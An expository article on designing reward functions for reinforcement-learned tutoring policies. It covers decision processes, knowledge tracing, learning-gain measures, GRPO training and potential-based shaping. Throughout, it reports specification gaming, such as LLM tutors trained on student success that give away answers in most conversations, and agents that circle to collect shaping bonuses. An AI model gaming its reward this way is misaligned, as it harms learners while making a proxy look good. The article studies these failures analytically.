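# Reward functions for learned tutoring policies: shaping, ablation and specification errors

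## Teaching as a sequence of decisions under a reward

A learned tutoring policy is a rule for choosing what a tutor does next, produced by training rather than written by hand. The training is usually reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number for what happened, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher numbers. The rule that assigns those numbers is the reward function. In tutoring, an action might be a question, a hint or the choice of the next exercise, and the number represents how much the student learned. Researchers have worked on the problem since the early 1960s, at first with teaching machines and lists of foreign words, and more recently with large language models that tutor in free conversation.

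Learning can't be observed directly, so the designer has to reward the tutor for something related that can be measured. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to tutor a second model, which played the student, on mathematics problems. In one version, the reward was the share of correct answers when the student tried the same problem again after the conversation. The student's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points, compared with 11.3 with the same tutor before training. But the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3% before training, according to a separate model that read them. Some tutors in this series stated the answer outright, and others left the student a small step such as "2+3=?".

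The training had worked as specified. The student could still see the conversation when it tried again, so an answer from the tutor earned as much reward as one it worked out itself. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, point out that under such a test, the easiest way to raise the reward is to tell the student the answer.

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) used a slightly different reward in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*. Half of each tutor message's score came from the predicted chance that the student's next reply would be correct, and half came from a rubric of good teaching that included withholding the answer. Their tutor mostly learned to ask easier questions. In a problem about strawberries that cost $50 a dozen, GPT-4o told the student to recalculate the total profit, while the trained tutor asked what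 $50 divided by 2 is. Across the test set, the predicted chance of a correct reply was 0.65 for the trained tutor and 0.49 for GPT-4o. Whether the easier question is better teaching depends on what the student could already do, and the reward had no term for the student's existing ability.

### The parts of a decision process

The standard formal model for problems like these is the Markov decision process, in which an agent acts repeatedly and its actions change the situation it faces.

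The **state** is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For a vocabulary tutor, it might be which words the student knows. For a conversational tutor, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues define it as the whole conversation so far. "Markov" means that the next state must depend only on the present state and action, not on how the process got there. A state that contains the full history meets this requirement trivially.

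An **action** is one of the things the tutor can do at that point, and the **transition** is the rule, usually probabilistic, for how the state changes afterwards. If the tutor asks for the next step of a calculation, the student may get it right, get it wrong or ask for help, each with some probability. The **reward** is the number that the reward function then assigns. It might be 1 for a correct answer on a final test and 0 otherwise, possibly minus a small amount for every minute of teaching. A **policy** maps what the tutor has observed to an action, or to probabilities over actions. It can be a simple rule, such as "If the student has failed twice, give a hint", or a language model that writes the tutor's next message.

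The **horizon** is the number of steps over which the tutor collects reward. Anything that happens later has no effect on training, even if the designer cares about it. Macina and colleagues trained tutors on conversations that each covered a single problem and lasted at most 22 turns, and found that setting the student independent work fell to 0.0% of the tutor's moves. They attribute this to the horizon, because independent work benefits the student on later problems, after the episode has ended and the reward is fixed.

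The **discount**, usually written γ, is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step it lies in the future. A tutor that receives rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on maximises the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With γ = 0.9, a correct answer ten turns from now is worth about 35% as much as one now, which gives the tutor a strong incentive to produce the answer now. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues apply no discount and give a single reward at the end. This removes the pressure to hurry, but the tutor clearly still had an incentive to tell students the answer.

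Unlike a chess player, a tutor cannot see the most important part of the state, which is what the student knows. Answers are imperfect evidence of this, because students sometimes guess correctly or slip on skills they have mastered. Suppose a tutor thinks a student is equally likely to have mastered a skill or not, that a student without the skill guesses correctly a quarter of the time, and that a student with it slips a tenth of the time. After one correct answer, the probability of mastery is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.125), or about 0.78, which leaves about a 22% chance that the student guessed. A decision process with a hidden state like this is called a partially observable Markov decision process, and the tutoring policy has to act on the record of what the student has said and done.

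Macina and colleagues set up their tutor this way. The tutor sees the problem and the conversation, but not the student's prior knowledge or misconceptions. Each question can therefore reveal what the student knows as well as change it. A reward based only on the change encourages diagnosis only to the extent that it improves later teaching within the horizon.

### From teaching machines to a theory of instruction

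The idea of applying Markov decision processes to teaching is almost as old as their mathematics. In 1960 Ronald Howard published one of the founding books on these processes and a two-page paper suggesting that computers could fit the sequence of instruction to each student. His doctoral student Richard Smallwood built such a system at MIT from a microfilm reader, an electric typewriter and an IBM 709 computer, and used it to teach twenty students a miniature geometry with exactly six points. After each answer, the computer chose the next block of text using the student's record so far and the records of earlier students. Smallwood left the criterion for a good choice to the educator, but his suggestions included the rise in test score from before teaching to after, and that rise divided by the time spent. Both are what would now be called reward functions. The teaching problem later prompted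 Smallwood's student Edward Sondik to write an early general treatment of decision processes with hidden states.

*Ingredients for a Theory of Instruction*, by the Stanford psychologist Richard Atkinson (1972), is the clearest early statement of what such a system needs. A theory of instruction prescribes how to teach, whereas a theory of learning describes how people come to know things. Using the language of decision theory and control theory, Atkinson argued that nobody can derive an optimal way of teaching without first specifying four things, which correspond closely to the terms above.

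| Atkinson's ingredient | Part of the decision process | In his vocabulary experiment | In a conversational tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model of the learning process | States and transitions | Each word is unknown, known for now, or known permanently | A second language model replies as the student |
| Admissible instructional actions | Actions | Which word to test and study next | Any message the tutor can write |
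| Instructional objectives | What the reward counts, and when | Words translated correctly a week later | The problem solved after the conversation |
| A scale for costs and payoffs | The size of the reward | Every word counts the same; costs are equal | Share of correct attempts, less any penalty |

The policy is absent from the list because it is what one derives from the other four.

The vocabulary experiment is worth following through. Students had 336 trials, over about two hours, to learn 84 German words, and took a test on all of them a week later. On each trial a student tried to translate one word and then saw the correct translation. Atkinson compared three ways of choosing the word: at random, by the student's own choice, and by a policy computed from a model of memory. In the model, study moves a word from unknown to known with probability c, and a fraction b of those moves are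 permanent; study makes a temporarily known word permanent with probability a. A temporarily known word can slip back to unknown when the student makes an error on another one. The model assumes that only permanently known words survive the week. So the policy picked, from the words on display, the one most likely to become permanent if studied now, which is the one with the highest value of

a × Pr(known for now) + b × c × Pr(unknown).

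This method plans only one trial ahead. Computers at the time could not plan over all the remaining trials, but simulations suggested that planning one trial ahead was nearly as good.

A week later, the students taught by this policy translated 79% of the words, compared with 58% for those who had chosen for themselves and 38% for the random group. During the session, however, the random group gave the most correct answers and the policy's group the fewest, because the random group spent many trials on words it already knew. A reward of one point per correct answer in the session would therefore have ranked the three methods in the opposite order from the test a week later.

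Atkinson's other example concerns the third ingredient, the objective. He considered how to divide a fixed amount of computer time among first-grade children learning to read, given a fitted curve for how each child's test score rises with time. Maximising the class average raised the predicted average by 15% over equal shares, but also raised the variance of scores by roughly 15%, because the fast learners got the time. Maximising the average on condition that the variance did not grow gave a predicted 8% gain and 6% less variance. No school had yet tried either allocation. Both calculations used the same model of learning and the same available actions, and differed only in the objective. Atkinson thought such choices manageable for a single task, but he called the problem of determining a skill's value to a person or a society "virtually intractable over the long term".

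Work on optimal teaching policies nearly stopped from the mid-1970s until around 2000. It resumed with intelligent tutoring systems, which generated the data needed to fit models of students. Most of these later systems also chose from a menu of exercises or activities. Language models changed the actions available to a tutor. Atkinson's program could choose only the next word to study, so it could raise a score a week later only by improving what the student remembered, whereas a conversational tutor can write anything, including the answer.

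### What theories of teaching say about help

Several ideas from the psychology of teaching recur in these rewards, most of them about how much help to give and when.

The **zone of proximal development** is Lev Vygotsky's term for the tasks a learner can do with help but not yet alone. Easier tasks teach little, and the learner cannot do harder ones even with help. In a decision model, the value of an exercise therefore depends on the student's hidden state, and the zone moves as the student learns.

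**Scaffolding** is temporary help, such as a hint or a problem cut into steps, that lets a student do what they cannot yet do alone. VanLehn and colleagues (2007) describe a study by Wood and Middleton in which adults taught young children to assemble a puzzle. The children gained most when the tutor adjusted the help to give them just enough information to move forward. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the whole assembly and then asking the child to repeat it, an approach Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

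**Fading** means withdrawing that help as the student becomes able to work alone. If a tutor scaffolds well but never fades, its students may succeed only with its help, and a test taken with the tutor present would not reveal this.

The **expertise-reversal effect** is the finding that support which helps beginners can stop helping, or do harm, once a learner knows more. Novices tend to learn well from worked examples, while more advanced students often learn more from solving problems themselves, so a policy that ignores the student's state cannot suit both.

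The **spacing effect**, known since Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments of 1885, is that people remember material better when repetitions are spread out than when they are bunched together. Its benefits appear over days or weeks, so no reward computed at the end of one conversation can measure them.

Most of these decisions involve what Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named the **assistance dilemma**. A tutor has to give enough help to keep the student from getting stuck, while leaving the student something to do. *Assistance dilemma*, a summary of their position by the learning science research centre LearnLab, treats this as a matter of measurement, in which the best level of assistance depends on the goal of instruction and on what the student knows relative to that goal. This isn't yet a full theory, because it doesn't specify how much help to give for a particular goal and level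 of knowledge. Anyone designing a reward function for tutoring has to settle that somehow, even if only by leaving it to the optimiser.

### Training a language model on whole dialogues

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities so that sequences that earned a high reward become more likely.

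One option is to train on single messages. Scarlatos and colleagues took existing conversations, collected several candidate tutor messages for the same point, and trained their model to prefer the higher-scoring message in each pair. This method is stable and takes little compute, but its horizon is one reply, so a question that confuses the student now and helps four turns later can only score badly.

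Training on whole dialogues extends the horizon to the full conversation. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' system, the tutor model and a fixed student model discuss a problem for up to 16 turns. The student then attempts the problem several times, other language models grade the teaching, and the program combines the results into one score for the conversation. The program must then convert that score into credit or blame for the tutor. The raw score is a poor guide because 0.6 may be excellent on a hard problem and very bad on an easy one.

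The older solution trains a second network, often as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for solving mathematics problems, does without it. The program samples several attempts at the same problem and compares them with one another. For attempt i with reward rᵢ, the credit, or advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

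The tutoring version uses groups of eight dialogues. If four earn a reward of 1 and four earn 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successful dialogues get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Training then raises the probability of every token the tutor wrote in the successful dialogues and lowers it in the others. The student's words are excluded because the student is part of the environment. A cap limits how much any one update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and a penalty discourages the tutor from drifting far from a reference model. The updated tutor then holds new conversations, and the cycle repeats.

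GRPO and its relatives were still standard in 2026. One practical advantage is that sampling a group of attempts in parallel takes about as long as sampling one, according to *SLEA-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents over many turns. Macina and colleagues used a variant they describe as more stable.

Under this method, all of the tutor's turns in a dialogue share the same credit, so a poor hint also becomes more likely if the conversation ended well. Only averaging over many conversations can correct this. Adding a constant to every reward in a group changes nothing, because the mean rises by the same amount. If all eight dialogues receive the same reward, every advantage is zero. Training then favors neither behavior, even if the tutor explained patiently in four dialogues and dictated the solution in the other four.

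## Choosing a measurable stand-in for learning

Someone has to define the reward before any algorithm can train a tutor. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) describes a large online practice system whose designers wanted to increase students' knowledge and engagement. They could observe neither, and had only a log of what students did on the website. The researchers and teaching experts listed outcomes that a program could compute from the log, such as how many seconds a student spends on later questions after receiving help.

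Most tutoring rewards start from one of seven measures.

| Measure | Best behaviour for the tutor | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers during practice | Ask what the student already knows, or help until an error is unlikely | Whether the student learned anything |
| Estimated mastery above a threshold | Work on skills just below the threshold, then drop them | Progress that stops short of the threshold or goes beyond it |
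| Time to mastery | Reach the threshold in the fewest exercises or minutes | Retention, and practice that pays off slowly |
| Test straight after teaching | Teach what the test covers, even if it fades quickly | Forgetting |
| Test after a delay | Prefer what lasts, and return to half-known material | Teaching time, and skills outside the test |
| Learning gain | For one student, the same as for the test behind it; across students, go where the gain per minute is highest | Whatever that test leaves out |
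| Engagement | Keep the student from leaving | Whether the activity teaches |

A designer can also reward teaching that a theory recommends instead of measuring learning. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, gives a full point when an exercise's difficulty matches the student's current skill, and less as the gap between them grows.

### Correct answers and estimated mastery

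Correct answers during practice are easy to collect and arrive after every question, which simplifies training. However, the tutor has more control over them than over any other measure, because it picks the questions. In Atkinson's vocabulary experiment, the group with the most correct answers in the session remembered the fewest words a week later, and in some later trials practice scores rose while exam scores did not. Rewarding completed tasks has a similar weakness. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026), which concerns when students should get access to generative AI, combines a large reward for finishing the current task with a small penalty for each time step. On their own, those two terms would favour any help that gets the task done sooner. The reward function also includes three terms based on theories of learning.

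A better measure would allow for lucky guesses and careless slips. Bayesian knowledge tracing does this by keeping a running estimate of the probability that a student has learned each skill. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes its use in a tutor for the programming language Lisp, where the skills were 35 separate coding rules. The model assumes that a student either has or hasn't learned a rule, may learn it at each opportunity to use it, and never forgets it. It has four parameters per rule: the probability that the student knows the rule before first using it, and the probabilities of learning it at each opportunity (t), guessing correctly without knowing it (g), and slipping despite knowing it (s).

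If the estimate before an answer is p, Bayes' rule gives the estimate after it:

- after a correct answer, p′ = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g];
- after a wrong answer, p′ = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)].

The student may also have learned from the attempt, so the new estimate is p′ + (1 − p′)t. In the earlier example, with a guess rate of 0.25 and a slip rate of 0.1, one correct answer raised the probability of mastery from 0.5 to 0.78. Adjusting for a learning rate of t = 0.2 raises it to 0.83, and a second correct answer, with the same adjustment, raises it to 0.96.

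Corbett and Anderson's tutor kept assigning exercises until the estimate for every rule in the section had reached 0.95. This is a form of mastery learning, in which students move on only after showing that they know the current topic. Such a system has no explicit reward function, but it acts as if it received a reward of 1 whenever an estimate reaches 0.95 and 0 otherwise.

The designer presumably wants to award a point for each skill the student has actually learned. With unlimited time the two rewards may lead to much the same teaching, but with limited time they can lead to different choices. Suppose the tutor has time for one more exercise and can choose between two skills, both with the guess, slip and learning rates above.

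| | Skill near the threshold | Skill far below it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the exercise | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Chance that the estimate passes 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Expected rise in the probability that the student knows the skill | 0.012 | 0.12 |

The threshold reward favours the first skill, although the student can expect to learn ten times as much from an exercise on the second. The tutor would earn the point just as often if the first exercise taught nothing, because a correct answer alone raises the estimate from 0.94 to 0.98. The tutor can therefore earn this reward by gathering evidence about the student as well as by teaching.

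Rewarding the tutor for the estimate itself, with no threshold, would fix this problem. A correct answer raises the estimate and a wrong one lowers it. Before any learning, these effects cancel out on average, so the tutor can expect to gain only by teaching. But this holds only while the model is right about the student, and a tutor that can talk can easily make it wrong. Suppose its hints raise the chance that a student without the skill answers correctly to 0.75, while the model still assumes 0.25. Two correct answers still bring the estimate to 0.96, although the true probability that the student has the skill is then about 0.74.

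Corbett and Anderson found signs that an estimate of 0.95 didn't mean the same thing for every student. The 25 students in their study each did 40 required exercises and between 1 and 49 remedial ones. Those who needed more exercises did worse on the quiz, with a correlation of −0.44 (−0.52 in an earlier assessment), which should not have happened if everyone who reached the threshold knew the material equally well. One explanation is that the tutor used the same learning rates for everyone and so overestimated the knowledge of students who made more errors. The quiz also used a different coding environment, and study habits may have differed, so the correlation doesn't prove that the estimates were wrong. Still, a reward based on the threshold would have been the same for all 25 students.

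**Time to mastery** uses the same threshold but gives a larger reward for reaching it sooner. Speed matters because a poorly tuned system can devote up to 58% of practice to skills the student has already mastered, according to earlier work cited in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* (Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, 2025). But a tutor under this reward can be expected to choose the exercises that raise the estimate fastest, which may be the easiest ones, and to stop as soon as the estimate reaches 0.95.

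Moving students on at a mastery estimate of 0.95 may be too early. Zhang and colleagues examined records from 543 students of Rori, a mathematics tutor that students in several African countries use through WhatsApp. Students who finished a lesson with an estimate of 0.98 or more answered 83% of questions correctly in the next lesson, compared with 69% for those between 0.95 and 0.98. The gap shrinks to about 4 percentage points after adjusting for differences between students and between problems. Rori didn't use mastery learning at the time, so the data can't show what would happen if a tutor held students back until they reached 0.98. They do suggest that the difference between 0.95 and 0.98 matters for later lessons, and a reward for speed favors moving students on before they reach 0.98.

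### Tests now and tests later

A test after teaching gives the tutor less control over the measurement, provided the tutor can't pass on the answers. To prevent this, some recent designs hide the conversation and set an unseen problem. The designer must still decide when to hold the test, and the timing can change which exercise is best.

Suppose the tutor can assign one exercise. An exercise on skill A teaches it with probability 0.5, but half of the students who learn it forget it before a delayed test. An exercise on skill B teaches it with probability 0.3, and nobody forgets it.

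| | Immediate test | Delayed test |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise on skill A | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Exercise on skill B | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A is the better choice on the immediate test and B on the delayed test, even though both tests are accurate and the student and exercises are the same. The choice also depends on the length of the delay, because A remains better as long as students keep more than 60% of what they learned, which they might do after a day but not after a month.

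Fishman, Keller and Atkinson's *Massed vs. Distributed Practice in Computerized Spelling Drills* reports a similar result with real children. Twenty-nine fifth graders practised some sets of words within a single day and others on alternate days over six days. They spelled the single-day words more accurately during the sessions, but remembered the spread-out words better 10 and 20 days later.

Atkinson's vocabulary model builds this difference into its three states. Atkinson (1972), in *Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary*, sets out the probabilities with which studying a word changes its state:

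| State before study | Permanently known after | Known for now after | Unknown after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently known | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Known for now | a | 1 − a | 0 |
| Unknown | b × c | (1 − b) × c | 1 − c |

As before, c is the chance of learning an unknown word, b is the share of newly learned words that become permanent at once, and a is the chance that study makes a temporarily known word permanent. The student translates both temporary and permanent words correctly, so the two states look identical until the test a week later, when the student remembers only the permanent ones.

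It follows that the value of studying a word depends on the date of the test. If the test came immediately after the trial, both known states would count, and studying a word would be worth

c × Pr(unknown).

On that measure, studying a word the student can already translate has no value. The delayed test uses the same value as Atkinson's policy, which also counts the chance of making a temporarily known word permanent, so such a word may be the best choice. The two-skill example is a special case in which the student starts out knowing neither skill. Skill A has c = 0.5 and b = 0.5, and skill B has c = 0.3 and b = 1.

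Atkinson's policy maximised the model's estimate of how many words the student had permanently learned. Atkinson used a test a week later to evaluate the policy, not to reward it. Such a stand-in is the usual compromise with delayed measures, because a delayed test score arrives long after the tutor's decisions, also reflects what the student did in the meantime, and comes too rarely for an algorithm that needs thousands of episodes.

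This compromise makes the reward only as good as the model. Atkinson also tested a policy that had the same objective but used one set of parameter values for all 84 words, treating them as equally hard. Its students translated 54% of the words a week later, slightly fewer than students who chose their own words and far fewer than the 79% under the policy with separate values for each word. That policy needed 420 parameters, which Atkinson estimated from a pilot study with the same words.

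### Gain over a starting score

A test score by itself gives the tutor credit for what the student already knew. The simplest correction is to subtract the score on a test before teaching. But a student who starts at 0.8 can gain at most 0.2, so many researchers divide by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (post − pre) / (1 − pre).

Normalized learning gain divides a student's improvement by the largest improvement possible from their starting score. A student who goes from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and one who goes from 0.8 to 0.9 also scores 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. *Do Micro-Level Tutorial Decisions Matter* (2010) used this measure as a reward, deriving one tutoring policy to raise it and another to lower it from the same records of human students. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) still uses it.

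Equal scores for the two students seem fair as a description of what teaching achieved relative to what was possible. Each student closed half of the gap to a perfect result, and the second could not have gained 0.4 however good the teaching was. The last few questions on a test may also be the hardest to get right.

Normalised gain is harder to defend as a reward. On a ten-question test, a student who improves from 0.2 to 0.6 has four more correct answers, but gets the same gain, 0.5, as a student who improves from 0.8 to 0.9 with one more. A single lucky guess therefore adds 0.5 to the gain of a student who started at 0.8, but only 0.125 to that of a student who started at 0.2. Losses are magnified in the same way, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 scores −1. The formula is undefined for a student with a perfect first test. A policy trained on these numbers will therefore learn a good deal from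 noise in the scores of strong students.

The formula also affects how a tutor should divide limited time between students. If a minute of teaching would raise either student's expected score by the same amount, the reward under normalised gain is four times as large for teaching the student who started at 0.8 as for teaching the one who started at 0.2, whereas under raw gain the rewards are equal. Atkinson faced the same kind of choice when dividing computer time among first graders, but here the choice is built into a formula that looks like a technical correction.

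Correcting for the initial score, however, does not change the best policy for a single student. That score is fixed before the tutor starts, so the tutor can raise the gain only by raising the later score. In group-relative training of the kind that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used, the correction has no effect if every dialogue in a group starts with the same student at the same score. Subtracting the group mean removes the initial score, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the denominator of the normalised gain, so raw score, raw gain and normalised gain produce identical updates.

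Raw gain and normalized gain stop being equivalent once the reward contains another term, such as a penalty for time. One more correct answer out of ten raises normalized gain by 0.5 for a student who started at 0.8 and by 0.125 for one who started at 0.2, so normalized gain justifies spending four times as long to get that answer from the stronger student.

### Time and engagement

Some systems have optimised a measure other than learning, on the reasonable assumption that learning would improve with it. Beck et al. (2000), in *ADVISOR*, built a program that learned from data how to teach, and tested it in a grade school as part of a tutor called AnimalWatch. The program aimed to minimise the time students spent on each problem, and it did reduce that time. Students who finish problems faster may cover more material. But a tutor can also reduce the time per problem by setting easier problems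 or giving more of the solution, and this goal does not distinguish those changes from better teaching.

The case for rewarding speed often rests on a correlation. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* trains one policy on normalised gain alone and another on gain combined with training time, citing a finding that students who respond more slowly tend to get lower final exam scores. That makes response time useful for estimating what a student knows, but it doesn't show that making students faster will teach them anything. In the tutoring system that produced the data, students could solve the next step themselves, work on it with the tutor or watch the tutor do it, and watching is presumably often the quickest.

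The reward's weight on time matters a great deal. *Simulated Human Learning in a Dynamic, Partially-Observed, Time-Series Environment* (2025) tests this fairly cleanly by varying only that weight and keeping the simulated students the same. As the weight approaches zero, the penalty for tutoring disappears and the best policy is to tutor as much as possible. At high weights, the trained policy earned a very high reward, but fewer students passed than under constant tutoring. A simple hand-written rule, which tutored students until they were safely on course to pass and then stopped, did about as well as the trained policy or better on both reward and pass rate at every weight except the highest. So we can't attribute all of a trained policy's behaviour to the reward, because training may also have failed to find the best policy.

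In a study with real students, *Improving Learning & Reducing Time* (Shen, 2019) trained policies for a university logic tutor to choose between worked examples and problems to solve. The reward was learning gain for some policies and time for others. Compared with random choices, the policies helped some students significantly, while the rest learned regardless of policy. If many students are insensitive to the tutor's choices, a change of reward may be hard to detect in average results even when it changes the teaching.

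Other designers combine several measures. *IntelliCode* (2025), a tutoring system made of several language-model agents, adds the rise in estimated mastery to a bonus for successful reviews, then subtracts penalties for hints and for time beyond what the problem should take. The review bonus gives some credit for retention. The weights determine how much each measure counts relative to the others. With a weight of 1 on mastery and a penalty of 0.05 per hint, for example, a hint that raises estimated mastery by 0.04 lowers the reward, regardless of its effect on the student's confidence.

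Engagement is attractive as a reward when students are free to leave. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (2014), Mandel, Liu and colleagues trained a policy to order the material in Refraction, an online game in which players split laser beams into fractions to power spaceships. The game taught seven concepts, each through two to four levels, and the policy chose six of them one at a time. The policy earned 1 point for each concept a player completed after the first, but the last concept counted only if the player also completed a test level at the end.

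The researchers trained the policy on records from 11,300 players who had seen the concepts in random order, then tested it on new players, with 500 in each of four conditions. The game designers' sequence did no better than random ordering, and the adaptive policy earned 32% more reward than either. The difference was 0.38 concepts, or about one extra level per player.

Mandel and colleagues defend the measure on the grounds that testing what players had learned was, in their view, impractical, because players could quit at any time. Players have to keep playing to learn from the game, and completing a concept takes some mastery of it. Mandel and colleagues also acknowledge that players can get through most levels by trial and error, which is one reason the first concept earned no reward. The arguments for completion as a sign of learning are good under an ordinary sequence, but weaker when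 a policy chooses the sequence to maximise completion. The trained policy seemed to give players who did well in the introduction a concept involving mathematics, and those who did poorly a spatial one that involved none. That may be good teaching, since a frustrated player might otherwise leave, but it may also keep weaker players busy with the part of the game that has no fractions in it. The count of completed concepts can't be used to distinguish the two.

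*Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) gives engagement a different role. Instead of paying for it, the designers replace the fixed discount factor with the estimated probability that the learner will continue:

value of an exercise = learning reward now + Pr(learner stays) × value of what follows.

Suppose a hard exercise earns a learning reward of 0.3 and keeps 60% of learners, while an easy one earns 0.1 and keeps 90%. If the rest of the course is worth 1.0, the easy exercise is better, at 1.0 against 0.9. Near the end, when only 0.5 remains, the hard one is better, at 0.6 against 0.55. Keeping a learner is worth as much as the learning still to come, so an entertaining exercise that teaches nothing earns credit only if it leads to one that teaches something. The learning reward in the formula still has to come from one of the other measures.

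## Reward shaping that keeps the best policy and shaping that changes it

A test at the end of a lesson gives the tutor one reward for perhaps twenty decisions. Early in training, when most lessons fail, nearly all of these rewards are the same, so the tutor has little to learn from. Designers therefore use reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards along the way, perhaps for a correct intermediate step or a rise in estimated mastery. Shaping often speeds up training, but the policy that maximizes the new total may differ from the one that maximizes the test reward alone.

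In the best-known failure of reward shaping, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for making progress. The program learned to circle and collect the extra reward, as Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes the mismatch that riding towards the goal earned a reward but riding away carried no penalty. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

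### The theorem and its proof

Give every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. The designer can choose any function, such as a rough guess at how close the student is to solving the problem. Each time the lesson moves from state s to state s′, add this to the reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that the best policies with the added term are exactly the best policies without it.

To see why, follow a lesson through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discount multiplies the second payment by γ and the third by γ², so the added terms come to

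(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)).

Everything cancels except γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps, the same cancellation leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the lesson never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the lesson ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. In both cases the shaping adds up to −Φ(s₀), which depends on the lesson's starting state, not on the tutor's actions. Every policy's score shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

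The proof holds even if Φ is inaccurate or the tutor cannot observe it. A designer who can look up a simulated student's true mastery could use it as the potential during training, even if the tutor sees only the conversation.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is also safe. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves a converse as well. According to its abstract, any other change may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the decision process. So a bonus of any other form misleads the learner in some decision process, but not necessarily in the one a particular tutor faces.

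Experiments with other kinds of shaping give mixed results. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds and gave some agents bonuses written and tuned by hand. These bonuses raised the success rate from 2.3% to 100% in a world where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, but lowered it from 27.2% to 17.7% in a world of four connected rooms. In the second world, the bonuses may have changed the goal or just slowed learning.

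### A lesson worth never finishing

Suppose finishing a lesson pays 1 and the discount is 0.9. At each turn the tutor can either finish or hold one more exchange with the student. The designer worries that the tutor will rush, and adds a bonus of 0.2 for every "productive exchange". A tutor that never finishes then earns

0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.2 + … = 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2,

which is twice what it would get for finishing at once.

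The same encouragement can be expressed as a potential of p for the unfinished lesson and zero for the finished one. Finishing at once then gives a reward of 1 + 0.9 × 0 − p = 1 − p. Each further exchange gives 0.9p − p = −0.1p, and an endless series of them has a discounted total of −p. The return from finishing at once is therefore higher by 1, whatever the value of p.

| Exchanges before finishing | No shaping | Bonus of 0.2 per exchange | Potential of 0.5 while unfinished |
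|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.41 | 0.09 |
| Never finishes | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |

The last column is the "no shaping" column minus 0.5 throughout. The bonus column runs in the opposite order.

The bonus lacked the final reward that a potential would have added. A potential of −2 for the unfinished lesson also adds 0.2 per exchange, since 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2, but it adds another 2 at the end, when the potential rises from −2 to 0. Finishing at once is then worth 3, and never finishing is still worth 2. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) gives the general rule that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as using a potential of c / (γ − 1) everywhere. Müller and Kudenko warn that this can change the best policy in tasks that end, because the final state's potential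 is no longer zero.

Smaller bonuses can be harmless. In this example, one more exchange delays the reward for finishing and reduces that reward's discounted value by 0.1, so with a bonus of 0.05 the tutor still does best to finish at once. A bonus of any size is harmless if every lesson has the same number of productive exchanges. Otherwise, the safe size depends on the discount and on the value of finishing in each situation, and a designer usually knows that value only roughly.

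Wang and colleagues found a problem similar to the endless lesson in a reward function that a language model had written. The function gave an agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward in the key-and-door world. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of attempts. At their discount of 0.99, a reward of 0.02 at every step adds up to as much as 2 over an endless episode, the same as the tutor's bonus.

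### Endings, changing potentials and starting values

Designers can easily forget that the potential must be zero at the end of the lesson. Bahrpeyma attributes this condition to a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ and notes that a learned potential won't satisfy it unless the designer imposes it. Suppose the potential measures how engaged the student seems, and its value is still 1.2 when a lesson ends pleasantly but without a solution. With a discount factor of 0.9, shaping adds 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 for ending that way, more than the reward of 1 for solving the problem.

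Müller and Kudenko extend the condition to episodes that training cuts off after a fixed number of steps. This matters for conversational tutors, which usually have a turn limit. If a dialogue keeps its last potential when it hits the limit, the tutor earns reward for looking close to a solution.

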